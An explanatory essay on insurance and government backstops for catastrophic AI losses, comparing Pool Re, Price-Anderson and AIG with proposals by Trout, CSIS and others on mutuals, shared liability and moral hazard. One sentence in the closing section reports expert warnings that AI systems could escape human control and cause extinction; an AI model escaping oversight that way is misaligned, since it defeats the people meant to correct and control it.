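Britain created Pool Re in 1993, after an IRA bombing campaign drove reinsurers out of the market. Pool Re is a mutual that reinsures its member insurers. Each member pays its own share of a loss first. Pool Re then pays from reserves built up from premiums, and the Treasury lends it money only if those reserves run out. Pool Re pays the Treasury for this guarantee. In 2018 it began to cover physical damage from cyberterrorism, a precedent for extending such a scheme to digital risks.

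| Arrangement | Who pays first | What brings in public money | What the state receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIG's rescue | AIG, until it ran out of cash | An emergency decision by officials | Nothing in advance, but interest and shares afterwards |
| Price-Anderson | The plant's insurers, then all reactor owners | A new decision by Congress | Very small fees |
| US terrorism programme | Insurers | A certified attack with industry losses above $200 million | Nothing in advance, but possible surcharges afterwards |
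| Pool Re | Insurers, then Pool Re's reserves | Pool Re's reserves running out | A regular payment for the guarantee |

Pool Re is the best model for charging for a guarantee, because the state gets paid even in years without an attack. Price-Anderson is better at making an industry pay for its own accidents.

### Proposals for AI

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) argues that governments should require insurance only from the few developers at the frontier, and only for specific catastrophes. Each developer would need at least about $2 billion of cover. The policy could not exclude attacks with biological or chemical weapons, failures of critical infrastructure, or widespread failures of AI agents. The insurer would need a high credit rating and could not be a captive that insured only that developer.

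The ban on such captives matters because no outsider checks the judgment of a company that insures itself. Trout also rejects a broad mandate with limits of around $100 million, because insurers would compete for that business, charge too little while they waited for data, and exclude catastrophes if the rules allowed it.

Insurers told Trout that a few of them might sell a policy of a few hundred million dollars for an annual premium of roughly 6 to 10 percent of the limit. Trout expects insurers to refuse coverage above about $500 million. The government would therefore encourage developers to form a mutual, an insurer they would own together. If the developers didn't form one, the government could force insurers to cover them jointly through a special pool, probably at higher prices.

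Trout and colleagues describe another proposal, shared residual liability. If a catastrophe bankrupted the developer responsible, the rest of the industry would owe what the developer couldn't pay. Trout had also proposed, in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), making developers strictly liable, so that victims would not have to prove carelessness. The liability would be capped and would also cover near misses, events that could easily have become catastrophes, so a developer might pay while it still had money.

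CSIS wants Congress to prepare a federal backstop for AI losses in stages. The government would first build a database of AI incidents, and regulators would map which losses insurers won't cover. Congress would then decide how much to promise. CSIS cites a sketch in which private insurance would cover about $500 million, an industry pool would cover losses up to the low tens of billions, and the government would backstop losses above that.

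Two insurance scholars, Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, doubt that the problem is so serious. According to CSIS, they argue that existing policies already pay some AI claims and that a specialist market will grow, as it did for cyber insurance. They may well be right about chatbot errors and bad advice, but that market seems much less likely to grow large enough to cover a disaster costing hundreds of billions of dollars.

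### Can a handful of developers insure one another?

A mutual of five similar companies is a poor way to spread losses. Suppose five developers each buy $2 billion of cover and pay 8 percent of that amount, or $160 million, in premiums each year. The mutual collects $800 million a year and needs two and a half years of premiums to pay one full claim. If a weakness shared by their models causes five full claims at once, it owes $10 billion, or twelve and a half years of premiums.

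The members would also find it hard to put in more money after a serious AI disaster, because customers might leave all the developers and investors might refuse to fund any of them. The nuclear scheme has some of the same weakness, but it spreads payments across 95 reactors, and the first $500 million comes from insurers with many other lines of business.

Shared residual liability could even create a new channel for contagion, because it would tie together companies that previously had no obligations to one another. If one of five developers causes $30 billion of harm and can pay only $10 billion, the other four owe $5 billion each. If one of those four fails because it can't pay, the remaining three owe more.

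Price-Anderson's limit on yearly payments offers a remedy. The government could pay victims immediately, and the four developers could repay the $20 billion with interest over ten years, at $500 million each per year. The government would be lending the industry cash it didn't have yet, and taxpayers would lose money only if the developers failed to repay.

In *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, a reply to critics of AI insurance, Trout (2026) largely concedes the point about spreading risk, writing that pooling is not very effective for rare, enormous losses. The case for a mutual is that members who would pay for one another's mistakes have a strong reason to inspect one another. A mutual could also pay for safety research that benefits everyone and borrow engineers from its members. Trout and colleagues add that the mutual should work closely with reinsurers,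 though they don't expect reinsurers to supply most of the money.

This is a reasonable defense of the mutual as an inspector, but it doesn't solve the shortage of money. The defense also depends on rivals being willing to show one another how their systems fail. With only five members, each would have a lot of influence over the mutual's rules, and all five would save money if the mutual underestimated their risk. Requiring a high credit rating would help, although AIG had an excellent rating when it began selling swaps on CDOs.

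*When Algorithms Sail Without Owners* (Afroze, 2026) proposes a much wider group, modeled on the clubs that shipowners have used since 1855 to insure one another against claims such as injuries and damaged cargo. Twelve clubs now cover more than 90 percent of the world's ocean-going tonnage and share any claim above $10 million. Afroze would set up separate AI pools for finance, health care and hiring, with developers and their customers as members. Each pool would pay the first $50 million of a claim, all the pools would share the cost up to $500 million, and reinsurance would cover losses above that.

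A pool with more members would have more money and give any one developer less influence. But ships are mostly separate risks, since a collision off Singapore doesn't sink a tanker near Rotterdam. A hospital, a bank and a recruiter might all use the same AI model, and its failure could bring claims on all three pools in the same week. Wider pools would be useful for accidents that stay within one company or industry, but much less useful when a major model fails everywhere.

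### Would a backstop make developers careless?

A developer could pay $10 million a year for a safeguard that cuts the annual chance of a $20 billion disaster from 0.5 to 0.4 percent. It would prevent an average of $20 million of harm a year, so the safeguard is worth buying. Whether the developer has a financial reason to buy it depends on who would pay for the disaster.

| Arrangement | Developer's average saving per year | Worth $10 million to the developer? |
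|---|---|---|
| Developer can pay the full $20 billion | $20 million | Yes |
| No backstop, but the developer has only $5 billion to lose | $5 million | No |
| Developer pays the first $500 million, with a free backstop above it | $0.5 million | No |
| The same backstop, with a fee equal to the government's expected loss | $20 million | Yes |

A free backstop greatly weakens a developer's incentive to reduce risk. But refusing to offer one doesn't fix the problem, because a developer with $5 billion can't lose more than that. If the developer pays a fee that reflects the risk, reducing the risk saves it $0.5 million on its own share of the losses and $19.5 million on the fee.

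To set such a fee, the government would have to know that the chance had fallen from 0.5 to 0.4 percent, and nobody can measure AI risk that precisely. A more practical approach is to make specific safeguards a condition of the backstop. Trout and colleagues suggest security and transparency requirements, along with premiums that could pay for programs to deal with disruption caused by AI.

A government guarantee can change behavior before anyone claims on it. Investors might lend at lower rates to a developer that they expect the government to protect, which would let it grow faster without becoming any safer. CSIS says that its backstop would never pay out and would cost nothing if the optimists are right, but this accounts only for cash payments.

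Waiting for better data is also risky. CSIS itself notes that the cyber insurance market took about 20 years to mature, and if an AI disaster came sooner, officials would have to improvise again. Congress could settle now the order of payment and who has the authority to act, and decide later how much the government would commit.

### Which failures would count?

Price-Anderson works partly because a reactor is easy to identify. It has an address, a licensed operator and one federal safety regulator. The act also sends all claims to that operator, even if a supplier's faulty part caused the accident. After a severe release, victims need to show only their injury or damage, its cost, and that the radiation caused it. Ordinary US property and liability policies exclude nuclear accidents, so there is little doubt about which insurance applies.

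An AI model may run in many countries, inside software that other companies have built. Its developer might never have paid into a US pool, because it is abroad or because it published the model for anyone to download. Making the developer solely liable would simplify lawsuits, but a developer has much less control over a hospital that ignores its instructions than a reactor's operator has over the reactor. A hospital that could never be liable would also have less reason to follow those instructions.

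Litigation over what counts as a covered event could also take years. After the NotPetya cyberattack of 2017, the drug company Merck and its insurers fought over whether a policy exclusion for acts of war applied to about $1.4 billion of losses. They settled in January 2024, the day before New Jersey's highest court was to hear the case. CSIS therefore wants Congress to define in advance the type of model failure and the minimum loss, and to name the official who certifies the event.

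Some of the missing institutions may be on the way. Illinois now requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Under a bipartisan draft bill released in Congress in June 2026, a federal center would license independent organizations to inspect large frontier developers every six months. These steps would give a backstop better information and something closer to a single regulator, at least for US developers.

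### Do insurers make their customers safer?

Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff argued in 2025 that liability insurers probably won't price AI cover in a way that rewards safety. Their evidence comes mainly from cyber insurance, where insurers have struggled to tell which customers were careful. According to Trout, insurers sometimes found it cheaper to reduce a customer's legal liability than to prevent the next attack. Some supplied lawyers who kept investigators from sharing their findings with the breached company, since a written report could become evidence of negligence. This reduced the company's risk of losing a lawsuit but made it harder for the company to learn what had gone wrong.

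Trout agrees that this happens but thinks better rules can prevent much of it. Under strict liability, companies gain less by hiding evidence of carelessness, because victims don't have to prove carelessness. Cyber insurers have also improved, and many now scan customers' systems continuously and require controls such as a second login step. An AI insurer could similarly test a model by attacking it before agreeing to cover it.

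According to Trout, even a crude premium could do some good. An insurer that can't tell a safe developer from a reckless one could still charge both according to how widely they deploy their models, which would give each a reason to deploy less. But a careful developer would pay as much as a careless one of the same size, so the premium would give neither a reason to take more care.

Some of Trout's evidence shows that insurers can make money, not that they make customers safer. In 2017, the year of two major cyberattacks, US cyber insurers paid out only 32.4 percent of their premiums in claims. That suggests they had charged enough and limited their exposure, but it is weak evidence that their customers had better security. Trout also reviews research on pollution, which is more relevant to safety. Insurance seems to have reduced catastrophic accidents such as leaks from storage tanks, but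 it had a weak effect on frequent, minor pollution or made companies less careful about it.

Nuclear insurance is the most encouraging case. Insurers inspect plants, employ engineers and adjust premiums to what they find. In the 1970s they estimated that a serious incident would happen about once in 400 years of reactor operation, while a government report put the figure at once in 20,000. Trout says the insurers' estimate was roughly right. Serious safety incidents have since fallen by more than 90 percent. Insurers probably deserve some of the credit, but the NRC was regulating the same plants throughout, so it is hard to say how much.

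The two sides partly agree. Trout expects ordinary insurers to do little about AI catastrophes unless the law changes, and says that even skeptics accept that specialist insurers can reduce losses. According to CSIS, Schwarcz and Wolff want regulators to require standardized data on AI incidents, which Trout also supports. Schwarcz and Wolff's argument is a good reason not to rely on a general insurance mandate, but it is weaker against a specialist insurer with billions of dollars at stake and a right to inspect.

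Such an insurer might still depend on outside inspectors. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, warns that developers who choose and pay their own inspectors could shop around for a lenient one, as banks did with credit rating agencies before 2008. CSIS replies that the state would license the inspectors, that they could not own shares in the companies they inspect, and that an insurer relying on them would still have its own money at risk. But AIG also had its own money at risk and still trusted the agencies' ratings, so an AI insurer should do some of its own testing.

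### Losses that money can't repair

A scheme the size of Price-Anderson would cover well under 1 percent of the losses from a disaster as costly to the United States as COVID-19. The federal government could borrow far more than any industry pool could raise, but the people harmed by the disaster would have to repay the debt as taxpayers. Compensation also could not reverse any deaths. Some experts warn that AI systems could escape human control and, in the worst case, cause human extinction, which would make compensation impossible.

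The threat of having to pay also stops deterring developers once losses are large enough. A developer worth $500 billion loses everything in a $500 billion disaster and can lose no more in a $20 trillion one, so liability gives it no extra reason to prevent the larger disaster. Charging for near misses would help a little, because the developer would still be solvent, but someone would have to notice the near miss and judge how bad it could have been.

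The worst risks therefore need rules that apply before a model is in use, such as safety tests, protection against theft, and limits on who can use dangerous abilities. Trout accepts that insurance is "not a substitute for regulation" and thinks it is fair to worry that private oversight could crowd out public oversight. Insurers can sometimes help governments write better rules, as they did by lobbying for airbags in cars. Governments could help insurers by sharing summary results from classified tests of whether a model makes it easier to build a biological weapon.

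The nuclear industry has never relied on insurance alone. A company needs a license from the NRC to run a reactor, no matter how much insurance it has bought. If an AI model could help someone start a pandemic, a regulator would need the power to stop the model's release, even if an insurer would cover it.
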